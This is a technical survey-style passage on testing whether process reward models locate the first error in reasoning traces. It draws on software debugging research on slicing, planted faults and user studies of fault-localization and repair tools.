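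In the cosine program with a = 568, line 4 returns the n that line 3 set. Line 3 used the value from line 1 and ran because of the test in line 2. A programmer who traces the dependence back one step from line 4 finds the fault in line 3. This takes only one failing run. Given that run alone, Tarantula and Ochiai give all four lines the same score.

A page on the technical report *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* summarizes a comparison on 37 real and 37 injected faults in open-source C programs. Programmers using dynamic slicing would have to examine 14% of the code (42 lines) on average before reaching the fault, compared with 30% (157 lines) using statistical ranking, the family of methods that includes Tarantula. Checking the five most suspicious lines first and then switching to the slice reduced the share to 11%.

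The gap was narrower in the larger study by Soremekun and colleagues, and its direction depended on the faults.

| Faults | Dynamic slicing | Statistical ranking | Ranking, then slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 369 single faults | 21% | 26% | 15% |
| 295 real faults | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| 74 injected faults | 21% | 18% | 6% |

(The row for real faults gives three benchmarks equal weight, which is why it doesn't average out with the row below it to the overall figures.)

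Soremekun and colleagues also conclude that statistical ranking works better than slicing when a program has several faults. Averaged over programs, slicing required examining 31% of the code, while Tarantula, a statistical ranking method, required 17%. That difference comes from 14 faulty versions of small student programs. Slicing did slightly better on the other 74 versions, and the two methods were almost tied when averaged over all 88.

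Soremekun and colleagues excluded bugs that are fixed only by adding lines, because missing code leaves no faulty statement for a slice to reach. A slice of a reasoning trace would have similar trouble with a missing justification.

Slicing suits traces better than statistical ranking because a trace is a single run. In a short trace, slicing may rule out nothing. For example, the conclusion n = 28 depends on steps 1, 2 and 3, and step 1 depends on step 0, so the slice is the whole trace. Slicing becomes useful when the solver changes approach. In the version that ends with 142, the answer depends on the subtraction, the correct identity in step 5, and steps 0 and 1. The slice leaves out steps 2, 3 and 4, and the only error it contains is the one that made the answer wrong.

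### Drawing the dependences between reasoning steps

Finding the dependences between steps in a trace requires reading the text, whereas a compiler can work out most dependences in a program from its syntax. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use a language model to find them. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The model then checks each step twice, once on its own for wrong calculations and once against only its premises for bad logic. Finally, a search through the graph linking steps to their premises finds what they call accumulation errors, which are steps that pass both checks but rest on a wrong premise.

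In the cosine trace, step 2 fails because its identity is false. Step 3 passes and needs no premise, since cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true by itself. Step 4 also passes, but it relies on step 2, so the search marks it as an accumulation error. These labels distinguish the original error from its consequence, which a series of low scores doesn't do.

Checking steps against their premises made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate than giving the model the whole solution so far. Llama 3.1 70B's graphs included 97% of the premises in MATH problems, although only 70% of the premises it listed were real. For slicing, extra links are less harmful than missing ones because they only make the slice larger, while a missing link can remove the cause from it.

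Representing self-correction requires more than one type of link between steps. Step 5 mentions step 2 to reject it, so a model that listed step 2 as a premise of step 5 would mark the correction as an accumulation error. Lee and colleagues avoid this by using 14 types of link, including "attack" for a step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one. When pairs of human annotators worked separately on 31 traces, they agreed very closely on these links (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.92).

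Xie and colleagues face a related problem when they use later corrections to relabel steps. Their prompt counts a correction against a step only if the corrected flaw began in that step or resulted from it.

More recent work uses similar graphs. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that tells the model to identify the steps that support the conclusion, without correcting any mistakes. A slice needs those steps as its starting point. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) assigns a confidence to each link, so a researcher could check whether removing the doubtful links changes a slice. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) builds a tree of premises for each step to help people diagnose errors.

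*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats errors as passing to every later step. This is a sensible default, but not always true. If a later step used n = 28 only to conclude that n is even, its conclusion would be correct.

The same paper stresses that such a graph describes the written output, not the model's hidden reasoning. Lee and colleagues have evidence for this distinction, since measurements of which steps influenced which inside a model did not match the links in the text. The links in the text are the relevant ones for finding an error in a written argument, but they can't explain why the model made the mistake.

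### Cutting the trace at the error

A simple way to check how much a PRM's results depend on propagated errors is to cut each faulty trace just after its labelled first error and score it again. The cosine trace discussed earlier has its first error at step 3, and its five steps scored 0.97, 0.93, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM detects that the full trace is faulty, but only because of the low scores on steps 4 and 5, which follow from the error. After the cut, the three remaining scores are all above 0.5, so the PRM reports no error.

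Researchers don't need to rerun an ordinary PRM on the cut traces. Its scores never depend on later steps, so they can ignore the scores after the cut. The figure to report is the share of faulty traces that the PRM detects when given the full traces, compared with the share it detects when given the cut ones. For the imaginary PRM that flags each wrong step 30% of the time, that share would fall from 92% to 30%.

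Researchers have to rerun critics and PRMs that read ahead on the shortened trace, and these models' verdicts on the first error may change. If a critic flags step 2 only when it can also see "n = 28", it is probably inferring the error from the conclusion. Researchers should also cut some correct traces at similar points, in case the critic flags an error in any solution that stops halfway.

Cutting a trace right after its first error can also test the solver. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) does this and lets the model continue. To get credit, the model must acknowledge the mistake in the next step and correct it in the one after. This strict rule gives no credit to a model that notices the mistake three steps later, but it makes clear which error the model is responding to.

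### Repairing the error and its consequences

The other check is to correct the first error, rewrite the steps that depend on it, and see whether the scores for later steps recover. This works best when you also score an intermediate version in which only the error has been corrected.

| Version | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cos 208° = cos(−28°) | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | n = 28 | Step 2 |
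| Only step 2 repaired | cos 208° = cos 152° | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | n = 28 | Step 4 |
| Step 4 and its link to step 2 rewritten too | cos 208° = cos 152° | 152 is between 0 and 180 | n = 152 | None |

If the false identity and its consequences caused the PRM's low scores, steps 2 to 4 should all score high in the full repair. If step 4 still scores low, something else is lowering its score, perhaps the difficulty of the problem or a tendency to give final steps low scores.

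The partial repair tests for the opposite weakness. Step 4 no longer follows from the earlier steps, so its score should be low. A PRM that gives it a high score is responding to the corrected step 2 without checking whether step 4 follows from it. A low score for step 4 in the original trace could not show whether the PRM makes this check, because the low score might have carried over from step 2.

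Wang and colleagues used a similar repair to check their labels for coding agents, but they let the agent continue after the corrected step. The agent could then change any later step, so it could also have avoided a second, independent mistake. Rewriting by hand only the steps that depend on the first error keeps the second mistake in place, and the PRM's score should stay low at that step.

Repairing traces takes expert time, so researchers would probably repair only a sample. With 100 repaired traces, the margin of error for the share whose scores recover would be at most about ten percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a PRM whose scores usually recover from one whose scores rarely do.

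## Testing with planted errors and controlled edits

Repairing a trace requires an expert to find its error first. Planting an error in one step of a sound trace takes less work, because the researcher already knows where the first error is and doesn't need an annotator to find it. This avoids the disagreements that left about 30% of ProcessBench's candidate traces without a usable label. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that language models make by themselves, and a PRM that finds one kind may miss the other.

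### Seven techniques on planted and real faults

Software engineers relied on planted faults for years. Many of these are mutants, copies of a correct program in which a tool has changed one small thing, such as a minus sign into a plus sign. Pearson and colleagues tested whether results on such faults carry over to real ones. They reimplemented seven techniques on shared infrastructure and ran them on 323 real faults from open-source Java programs. They also planted 3,242 faults in the corrected versions of these programs, on the lines that programmers had changed to fix the real faults. The planted faults were therefore in the same places as the real ones, and the same developer-written tests exposed both.

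| Technique | Mean EXAM score, planted faults | Mean EXAM score, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| DStar | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | 0.079 | 0.206 |

Lower scores are better, so Metallaxis went from first place to sixth. Metallaxis and MUSE change the code, and the other five techniques are spectrum formulas.

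The study also rechecked ten published claims of the form "Ochiai beats Tarantula". On planted faults, seven held up, though only three of those differences were more than negligible. On real faults, none held up. Six differences were not statistically significant, and in the other four the technique reported as worse was better.

The sizes of the differences between techniques also changed from planted to real faults. Cohen's d measures this size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. MUSE was slightly worse than Tarantula on planted faults (d = 0.08) and much worse on real ones (d = 0.84). Ochiai's advantage over Tarantula shrank from 0.24 on planted faults to 0.10 on real ones, and the two techniques tied on 236 of the 323 real faults. The smaller number of real faults doesn't explain the loss of statistical significance on real faults. When Pearson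 and colleagues averaged the results for the planted faults that belonged to each real one, which left 323 data points of each kind, the differences on planted faults were still significant.

A planted fault can suit a particular tool. MUSE, for example, gives a line a high score if mutating that line makes failing tests pass. Suppose someone plants a fault in the corrected cosine program by changing `n = 360 - n` to `n = 360 + n`. MUSE tries other operators, turns the plus back into a minus, and every failing test passes. The original bug, `n = abs(180 - n)`, is harder for MUSE because swapping operators can't repair it. Almost none of the real faults in the study could be undone by a single mutation.

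Metallaxis's problem was instead that about 10% of real faults involve lines that the tool could not mutate, and those lines go to the bottom of the ranking. Metallaxis still ranked the fault higher than Ochiai did on 173 real faults and lower on only 131, but it ranked some faults so low that its average suffered. Ranking the seven techniques on each fault and averaging those ranks puts Metallaxis first on real faults. By that measure, planted faults are misleading about MUSE, which comes first on them and last on real faults.

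If similar language models wrote the errors in a PRM's training data and in the test, the PRM could likewise score well by recognizing how those models write errors. The medical PRM described earlier found the first error in 89.0% of solutions with planted errors, the kind it was trained on, but its F1 on ProcessBench was 55.3. The change of subject from medicine to mathematics may account for much of that gap.

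Failure on a planted error is stronger evidence than success. The identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) is false regardless of who wrote it, so a PRM that accepts it has made a mistake. But a PRM may reject it only because of something odd about the way the step was inserted.

### Datasets that build errors on purpose

PRMBench is the best-known benchmark of planted errors for PRMs. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, describe it as having 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. A language model wrote the errors, and people checked a subset. The categories include false statements, contradictions between steps and missing prerequisites, as well as redundant steps and circular arguments. A redundant step can be true, so PRMBench would penalize a PRM that follows ProcessBench's definition of an error and accepts the step.

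Two datasets from 2026 use a program to determine what counts as an error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build chains of logical steps from rule templates. A symbolic prover, a program that works out what follows from given premises, confirms every step. They then corrupt the conclusion of one step and use the prover to recompute the later steps from the corrupted one, so the error propagates as it does in the cosine trace. They reject the result if the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. For errors such as using a rule backwards, they check the direction of the rule instead, because the conclusion may happen to be true.

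Under this definition, a step is wrong if the steps before it don't support it. No annotator has to judge whether a gap in the argument is acceptable, so a perfect PRM could score 100%. By the earlier estimate, it would match a single human annotator's labels only about 70% of the time.

Chi and Wang tested five general language models on 100 of these traces, each 7 to 10 steps long.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error identified |
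|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |

They take the gap between the columns as confirmation that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. As with *AgentProcessBench*, though, much of the gap may arise because finding the first error takes several correct judgements in a row. At GPT-5's accuracy, four independent judgements would all be right 56% of the time, which is close to how often it actually found the first error. The clearest exception is Kimi K2.5, which judged more steps correctly than GPT-4o but found the first error less often than random guessing would, about 12% of the time on traces of this length.

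Training on these traces transferred only weakly to natural errors. Learning from 20,000 examples raised the average ProcessBench F1 of a PRM built on Llama-3.1-8B from 4.1 to 19.2, which is roughly what informed guessing would achieve. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses planning puzzles, such as moving stacked blocks into a given order. Its dataset, intended mainly for training, has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems. At each point in a solution, a program samples possible actions, and a planner that can find the shortest solution grades them.

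| Action | Grade |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of the puzzle | 0 |
| Legal, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Legal, but forces the solver to go back to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

The grade of 0.25 defines a decisive error exactly. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but fatal, because the puzzle can no longer be solved. The planner can establish whether a prefix can still lead to a solution, which rollouts can only estimate. Anyone using these grades to test localization still has to decide whether the first error is the first illegal move or the first fatal one.

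The solution always continues with the best action, and the graded alternatives branch off from it, so every bad action follows a sound prefix and no trace continues after an error. This data is useful for teaching a PRM to judge the next step, but it can't test whether the PRM distinguishes an original error from its consequences. Pisano and Navigli found that adding the puzzles to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data improved PRMs' performance on mathematical and other reasoning.

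### The same PRMs on PRMBench and ProcessBench

Pala and colleagues collected results for eleven PRMs on both benchmarks. They trained the two PathFinder models themselves, teaching them to check each step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies before scoring it. The table gives each PRM's rank in brackets.

| PRM | PRMBench (planted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 67.7 (1) | 69.5 (2) |
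| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 (2) | 73.5 (1) |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B-PRM800K | 65.0 (3) | 65.2 (3) |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.0 (4) | 41.0 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 (5) | 56.5 (4) |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 54.4 (6) | 28.4 (10) |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 (7) | 26.6 (11) |
| Math-PSA-7B | 52.3 (8) | 40.3 (7) |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 52.0 (9) | 38.4 (8) |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 (10) | 31.5 (9) |
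| Skywork-PRM-7B | 36.2 (11) | 42.1 (5) |

(The paper gives 58.5 as the ProcessBench average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, but its four scores average 56.5.)

The same three PRMs rank highest on both planted and natural errors. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.65 across all eleven PRMs but only about 0.1 among the eight below the top three. A PRM that does very well on planted errors therefore seems likely to do well on natural ones too, but among the other eight, rank on planted errors is little help in predicting rank on natural ones.

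We can't conclude from these results that PRMBench has the same problem as the planted software faults, because PRMBench and ProcessBench differ in more than the origin of their errors. The two RLHFlow models may do relatively well on PRMBench because PRMScore also gives credit for flagging wrong steps after the first. Skywork-PRM-7B may do worse on PRMBench partly because of a badly suited threshold, whereas Zheng and colleagues had tuned one for ProcessBench.

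The redundant and circular steps are not the main cause. Ranking the PRMs only by PRMBench's "soundness" categories, which cover false and inconsistent steps, gives the same order, except that the top two swap places and the two RLHFlow models tie.

The choice of benchmark can also affect design decisions. Pala and colleagues retrained PathFinder-PRM-7B without the distinction between mathematical errors and inconsistencies. Its PRMBench score fell by only 0.4 points, which alone would suggest that the distinction added almost nothing, but its ProcessBench score fell by 2.5 points.

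A fair comparison would copy the software study and change only the origin of the error. Suppose a natural trace has its first error at step 4. An expert corrects that step, and a language model then plants a new error in the same place. Both versions share the same problem, prefix and error position, so the same metric and threshold would work for both. If PRMs ranked differently on the two versions, the likely reason would be the origin of the errors.

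### Comparing a trace with its edited copy

Edits can also show what a PRM responds to, because they compare each trace with itself. A change that keeps the logic should leave the scores alone. A change that breaks the logic should lower the score at the broken step. Take a sound solution to the cosine problem:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: So cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152°.
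- Step 3: Therefore n = 152.

| Edit | What should happen to the scores |
|---|---|
| Reword step 2 | No change |
| Add "So far, we have cos 568° = cos 208°" after step 1 | No change for the original steps |
| Put the false identity in step 2 and recompute the answer | The score falls at step 2 |
| Change 568° to 500° in the question only | The score falls at step 3, and perhaps earlier |

An edit to step 2 can't affect an ordinary PRM's scores for steps 0 and 1, so if the score of step 2 falls, the edit must be the cause. This isolates the edit's effect more clearly than any comparison between different traces.

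Most published studies combine the step scores into one number before comparing the two versions, which hides where the scores dropped. Suppose a PRM gives a high score to the false identity but a low score to the wrong answer at the end. Its lowest score falls as expected, so the PRM passes even though that score is on the wrong step.

### Removing or swapping the question

Besides running the best-of-16 experiments described earlier, Xu and colleagues measured how much several edits changed a PRM's score. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM to score 32 solutions to each question. Among the deletions, removing the question changed the score least, and removing every step except the final answer generally changed it most. Replacing the question with one from another problem had a larger effect than removing it, and randomly changing its numbers had a larger effect still, especially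 on grade-school problems.

So the PRM uses the question when it has one, at least to detect a contradiction. It can work without the question partly because solutions tend to repeat the information they need. For example, Step 1 above contains the number 568, and a reader could reconstruct most of the question from that step.

Giving a PRM the wrong question can hurt its performance more than giving it no question. When an RLHFlow PRM chose among a small Llama model's solutions, hiding the question lowered accuracy by about two points, while substituting another problem's question lowered it by nearly ten, to 23.2%. That is slightly below the 24.8% for a single solution chosen without a PRM.

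These experiments did not test whether the models could locate an error, because Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution. They also recorded only the size of each change in score, not its direction, so a large effect could mean that the score rose.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did record the direction of score changes. They used GPT-4o to edit ProcessBench traces and compared two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution changed the total score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When they swapped the question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's stayed high.

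The difference fits what each PRM learned to predict. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which is almost zero for a solution to a different problem. Qwen's PRM is trained to identify the first wrong step, and swapping the question leaves each step internally valid. For example, steps 0 to 2 of the solution above are all still true with 500° in the question.

This reply is only a partial defense of Qwen's PRM. Step 3 gives 152 as the answer, but the answer for 500° is 140, so at least this last step should get a low score. Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen's lowest step score as the total, so a low score on that step alone would have brought the total down. The PRM probably checks whether each step follows from the steps before it but not whether the conclusion answers the question.

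Another edit inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. Qwen's total score then fell by almost the full range for some traces and hardly at all for many others. Skywork's changes were more spread out and smaller overall. This edit comes closest to testing whether the models can locate an error, because the false assumption has a definite place in the trace. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether the lowest score was at that place, but they could tell from the underlying step scores.

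Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs mainly detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, which locates the exact first error in about 55% of faulty traces even on the two hardest ProcessBench sets. Many of those errors are in fluent text. The edits do show that the PRM's mistakes follow a pattern, which an average over natural traces would hide. Deliberately optimizing text against a PRM can sometimes raise its scores for flawed reasoning far more than simple edits do.

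### Adding and reordering steps

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested edits that should make no difference. They added steps that only restate earlier ones, changed the order of steps that don't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". Their 4,687 traces came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For about half, they had the model plant an error near the middle of a correct solution.

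| PRM | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The 47.6% in the table is the share of traces whose total score rose by more than 10%, not the size of the increase. The 10% is relative to the original score, so a flawed solution that went from 0.10 to 0.12 would count.

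The total was the average of the step scores, and an average is easy to inflate. If a trace has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of a, the total changes by

m / (k + m) × (a − r)

The invented scores for the original cosine trace, 0.97, 0.93, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.30, average 0.64. Suppose someone adds a restatement after each of the first two steps, the PRM gives each restatement 0.95, and the other scores don't change. The average rises 14% to 0.73, which would count as inflation. But the largest drop is still at the false identity, so the PRM locates the error as well as before. A researcher who used the minimum instead of the average would see no inflation, because the lowest score is still 0.30.

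The result is therefore a warning about averaging step scores more than evidence about localization. It matters to anyone who uses an average to choose solutions or supply rewards, since padding a flawed solution with true restatements could raise its score.

Shihab and colleagues also measured how well the total scores correlated with correct final answers. For Math-Shepherd-7B, the correlation was 0.38 before any edit, and reordering the steps lowered it by 0.15. Adding restatements lowered it by 0.13 even though the average total fell slightly, so an edit can make scores less informative without inflating them. Part of the drop from reordering may be justified, because reordering can make the reasoning invalid. Three annotators checked 500 edited traces and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid, for instance because a step used a quantity before it was defined. The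 researchers removed the invalid traces they found, but others could remain among the traces nobody checked.

To turn this into a test of location, a researcher would have to update the labels, because the edits can move the first error. Adding two restatements before the false identity moves it from step 2 to step 4. Swapping two adjacent, independent calculations moves it one step earlier if the second calculation contained the first error. The researcher would also need a baseline that always picks the middle step, since the planted errors are near the middle and this guess would often be right.

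### Excess credit for plausible steps

A PRM can misjudge an edited solution by reacting to a harmless change or by accepting a harmful one. Agrawal and colleagues studied the second problem, which they call overcredit. They think the balance of the training data is partly responsible. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are "correct", although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, so a PRM that tends to accept steps will usually be right in training.

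Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one right and one wrong. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(r_right − r_wrong)

so training rewards a larger gap between the two scores and ignores their absolute level. To get more pairs, the researchers take a later step from the same solution and treat it as wrong at the current point. In the sound cosine solution, "therefore n = 152" would be a wrong continuation straight after step 0. It is true and relevant, but nothing supports it yet. They chose this method partly because artificial edits can leave superficial traces that a PRM learns to exploit.

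After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%, and rejected 12.7% of correct ones, up from 4.3%. Its PRMScore rose from 65.5 to 68.0. Training on the added data with the usual loss reduced the share of accepted wrong steps only to 67.0%, so most of the drop seems to come from the comparison between paired steps.

PRISM is the only one of these four studies with a direct result on location, because Agrawal and colleagues also tested it on ProcessBench. Averaged over the four sets, the share of faulty traces in which the PRM named the exact first error rose from about 62% to 66%. The share of sound traces it accepted fell from 89% to 80%, and the average F1 slipped from about 73 to 72. (These averages assume that the paper's table has two Omni-MATH columns in the wrong order, since the printed F1 doesn't fit the other values.)

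The PRM became much stricter about planted errors, but on natural errors it mostly missed fewer at the expense of more false alarms. Raising the original PRM's threshold might have had a similar effect. The training pairs may also have contributed to the false alarms. A PRM that learns to reject true steps because they come too early could also reject a step that skips an easy calculation, even though an expert would usually accept it.

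### Scoring the edited step

Researchers could use paired edits to test localization directly by scoring three versions of each trace: the original sound trace, one in which a language model has reworded a step without changing its meaning, and one in which the same model has introduced an error into that step and recomputed whatever depends on it. A PRM passes only if it reports no error in the first two versions and marks the edited step as the first error in the third.

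The reworded version catches a PRM that reacts to the editing model's style, since such a PRM would flag that version too. Scoring the three versions together also removes most of the reward for guessing. A checker that always picks the middle step fails every time because it flags the sound versions. One that returns "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise picks a random step would pass on about 1% of five-step traces.

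The edited steps should be spread over the trace roughly as natural first errors are, with more near the start. Researchers could also copy errors from natural traces, for instance by putting one solver's mistake into another solver's correct solution to the same problem. With 400 such sets of three, the pass rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

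## Whether a named location helps people and programs fix the error

Software researchers long assumed that a programmer who sees the faulty line understands the bug at once. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso called this assumption "perfect bug understanding" and tested it by recording how people debugged with a ranked list of suspect lines.

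### Two bugs and a ranked list

In the main experiment, 24 graduate students had up to 30 minutes to debug each of two Java programs. One was a 2,403-line version of Tetris in which the square block rose whenever the player rotated it. The other was NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files, which stopped with an error about mismatched tags when it read a file whose tags matched. One group used Tarantula's ranked list for Tetris and only ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other group did the reverse.

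| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the list | Without the list | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, whole group | 12:42 | 14:14 | No |
| Tetris, participants who fixed both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 | Yes |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 | No |

The only significant gain was among the ten strongest participants. Parnin and Orso selected them after the experiment, by their success on the same two tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A pilot with 34 other students also found a significant gain on Tetris, which makes it more likely that the list helped on that task.

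NanoXML was the harder task (10 participants fixed it, compared with 18 for Tetris), and its faulty line was much further down the list, at rank 83 rather than 7. The NanoXML failure also came with a stack trace, a record of which functions were running when the program stopped, so everyone had a place to start. It's impossible to tell from the experiment which of these differences made the list less useful.

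In a follow-up, ten more students used the list for both programs. For five of them, Parnin and Orso moved the NanoXML fault up from rank 83 to 16 and the Tetris fault down from 7 to 35. The better rank didn't help on NanoXML, where these five took 18:30, compared with 15:12 for the other five. On Tetris they took 12:36, compared with 10:12. Neither difference was significant, and with five people per group only a very large effect would have been.

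Four of the five overcame the bad Tetris ranking because another line from the same function ranked third. A near miss can therefore help a person, even though an exact-match score gives it no credit. A PRM that flags the step after the first error might help a reader in the same way.

Participants also used the list differently than its designers expected. They skipped ahead, turned back about ten times each on average, and looked for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug. Only those who fixed neither program went through it almost line by line. Ten participants clicked on the faulty line. One then stopped using the list, but the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. They may have spent some of that time ruling out other suspicious lines, but the delay suggests they didn't understand the bug as soon as they saw the faulty line.

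A line of code such as `n = abs(180 - n)` often looks harmless to someone who doesn't know what it should do. A reasoning step usually states a claim, which can be easier to check. For example, a reader can test the false identity in the cosine trace by trying one angle. So the assumption may hold better for traces than for programs, at least when the step is false in itself. It is less likely to hold when the step misreads the question or leaves out a case.

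The list had a benefit that the times don't measure. The Tetris bug was a wrong setting for the number of positions the square can rotate through. Several participants without the list left that setting wrong and instead changed the rotation code so that the square stayed in place. Nobody who used the list to fix the bug did this. The equivalent for a trace would be replacing the answer 28 with 152 but leaving the false identity in step 2.

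### Professionals and shorter lists

Later studies disagree about whether ranked lists help. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) found only five user studies published since 2011. In one from 2013, Gouveia and colleagues gave some of their 40 participants GZoltar, a tool that graphically displays how suspicious each part of a program is. These participants found a planted fault more than nine minutes faster than the rest.

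In 2016, Xie, Liu and colleagues reported the opposite from a much larger study of 207 participants and 17 tasks. Ranked lists saved no time, however accurate they were, and inaccurate ones could make debugging take longer. The researchers warned that such tools may weaken programmers' ability to find faults.

Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, objected that the participants were students and that the programs had only 17 to 500 lines, with planted bugs. People may not need a tool to debug code that short. But that makes the negative result relevant to PRMs, because a trace of five or ten steps is even shorter.

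Xia and colleagues ran a study in the same year with 36 professional developers and 16 real bugs from four Java projects totalling 257,000 lines. They simulated the tools with two kinds of list. One had the faulty code at a random place in the top five, and the other had it between ranks 6 and 10. The remaining entries were random lines that the tests had executed. Each group of 12 developers made 48 attempts.

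| | Fault in the top 5 | Fault at ranks 6 to 10 | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 47 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11.4 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

These are large gains, and the times understate them because they leave out failed attempts. In one bug, the division `dim / 2` dropped the fraction, and the fix was to replace it with `0.5 * dim`. All three developers with the more accurate list fixed it within 17 minutes, but none of the three without a list fixed it. One developer without a list suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the program's many calculations was causing it.

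The study also suggests why rank made no difference to Parnin and Orso's participants. At least 18 of the 24 developers with a list checked the first five lines in order, but only eight went on to the sixth. Moving a fault from rank 83 to 16, or from 7 to 35, doesn't help or hinder someone who stops after five lines. Similarly, in a 2016 survey of 386 practitioners by Kochhar and colleagues, about 74% said they would call a tool successful if it put the fault in the top five.

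Real tools are much less reliable than the simulated ones. Spectrum-based techniques ranked about 44% of faults in the top ten in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. If a list that includes the fault saves 10.1 minutes, as the weaker simulated list did, the tool saves time overall only if a list that misses the fault wastes less than about eight minutes (0.44 × 10.1 / 0.56).

Xia and colleagues also had no group that received a purely random list, so some of the benefit may have come from having any starting points. One developer who was new to the code said the list gave useful hints even though it ranked the faulty lines low.

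### When the suggestion is wrong

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from automated repair tools, which suggest a complete patch instead of a location. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (2024), Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun had 40 students debug real Java bugs. For each bug, a student received no suggestion, a correct patch written by a developer or a tool, or a deceptive patch that passed all the project's tests without properly fixing the bug. Students didn't know which kind of patch they had, and were warned in the instructions that passing the tests doesn't prove a bug is fixed.

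| Suggestion | Attempts | Submitted a correct patch | Submitted a patch that only passed the tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 38% | 15% | 24.9 minutes |
| Correct | 89 | 93% | 4% | 18.1 minutes |
| Deceptive | 40 | 20% | 68% | 23.5 minutes |

(The 89 attempts include nine that count twice, because the developer's patch and the tool's patch were identical for one bug.)

Students rated the deceptive patches lower than the correct ones but usually submitted a flawed fix. More experienced programmers were no better at rejecting the deceptive patches. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, saw the same pattern in 160 repair tasks by 20 participants. The participants spent longer on incorrect patches but were still easily misled.

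These results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool has to be. Let s₀ be the success rate without a suggestion, s_r the rate with a right one and s_w the rate with a wrong one. If a share a of the suggestions is right, they raise the overall success rate when

a > (s₀ − s_w) / (s_r − s_w)

With the students' figures, this is (37.5 − 20) / (93.3 − 20), or about 24%, so even a fairly poor tool would increase the number of correct fixes. But by the same calculation, the tool would increase the number of flawed patches that pass the tests unless at least 83% of its suggestions were right.

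PRMs may well fall between these limits. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels locates the exact first error in about 55% of faulty traces on the hardest ProcessBench sets. If flagged steps worked like suggested patches, showing people its output would produce more correct repairs but also more wrong ones that look right. The comparison is loose, since a patch shows what to change as well as where. Deceptive patches also pass tests, so a wrongly flagged step may be easier to reject.

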